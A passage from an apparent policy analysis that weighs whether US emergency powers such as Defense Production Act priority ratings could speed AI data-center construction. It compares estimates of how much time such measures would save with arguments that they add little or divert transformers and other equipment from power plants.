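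Lifland's group also estimated the effects of a repeated constraint, Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company may use each new model to improve the next one. The group estimates that a 14-day wait for each model throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. A lasting shortage of electricity is more like these repeated delays than like a single pause, although nobody has modeled emergency energy powers this way.

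### The case for a large speedup

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the most ambitious published estimate. It considers a government project that pools most of the country's AI chips and spends up to $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak. By the end of 2027, the project could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, around two years ahead of the existing trend.

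The project would need about 7.4 GW in one place. Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it, with the government using the Defense Production Act to give their equipment priority. The government could also take power from existing plants near a large campus.

Others have made a less dramatic argument for federal help. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and argued that the executive branch could do much to supply it without new laws. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the most acute limit on American computing capacity. If AI soon starts to speed up AI research, even a few extra months of computing power could have large effects later.

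Berg and Ho's estimate is a poor guide to what the president could achieve with today's powers. They estimated that pooling the chips would provide about one of the two years even if the electricity supply did not improve, but no emergency power authorizes that pooling. They also assumed that the president could requisition power plants under the Defense Production Act, but that authority lapsed in 1953. Their 7.4 GW target also looks out of reach now, since it is more than three times the power capacity planned for computing at Microsoft's Fairwater site in 2028. They acknowledged that a war could cut off the chips, and that companies need time for smaller experiments before a very large training run.

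The argument about self-improving research is harder to dismiss. If it is right, when the months are saved matters more than how many are saved, and a campus that opens in 2029 instead of 2030 may still miss the most important period. The government would then do best to focus on campuses that could open in 2027. Suppose ten finished 100 MW buildings are each waiting six months for a transformer, and officials find ten suitable ones in storage for delayed projects. Moving them would make 1 GW available six months sooner, with little loss to their owners. This would be worth doing, but there is no public count of such buildings, and officials could soon run out of spare transformers.

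### The case that the powers add little or backfire

Skeptics can point out that rich AI companies already pay to avoid many of the delays. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A priority rating would often give these companies something they were about to buy anyway.

A rating can even reduce the electricity available for AI. Suppose a rating gets a 500 MW campus its transformer six months early but delays a 1,000 MW power plant by four months. The campus gains 3,000 megawatt-months of operation, while the grid loses up to 4,000 megawatt-months of supply. If the plant was going to serve other data centers, the country ends up with less AI computing. To avoid this, officials would have to trace who was waiting for the diverted equipment, which the regulations don't require.

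Federal pressure can also provoke opposition that blocks more campuses than the pressure helps. Developers might wait for a priority rating instead of paying for new factory capacity, which would prolong the shortage.

Skeptics have a strong case against ratings for new commercial campuses, but they underestimate problems that money can't easily solve. Lawfare notes that off-grid power is expensive and risky, partly because the owner may be unable to sell the electricity after the data center closes. Spending more also won't speed up a slow grid study or remove a rule that prevents a company from using spare capacity. Patel estimated that enough batteries and backup plants could free about 20% of the American grid, or 200 GW, for data centers outside peak hours, though he admitted the regulation would be difficult. A tenth of that would be 20 GW, the low end of Epoch AI's projection for all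 American AI data centers in late 2027. Regulators could allow this through ordinary rules for flexible customers, without declaring an emergency.
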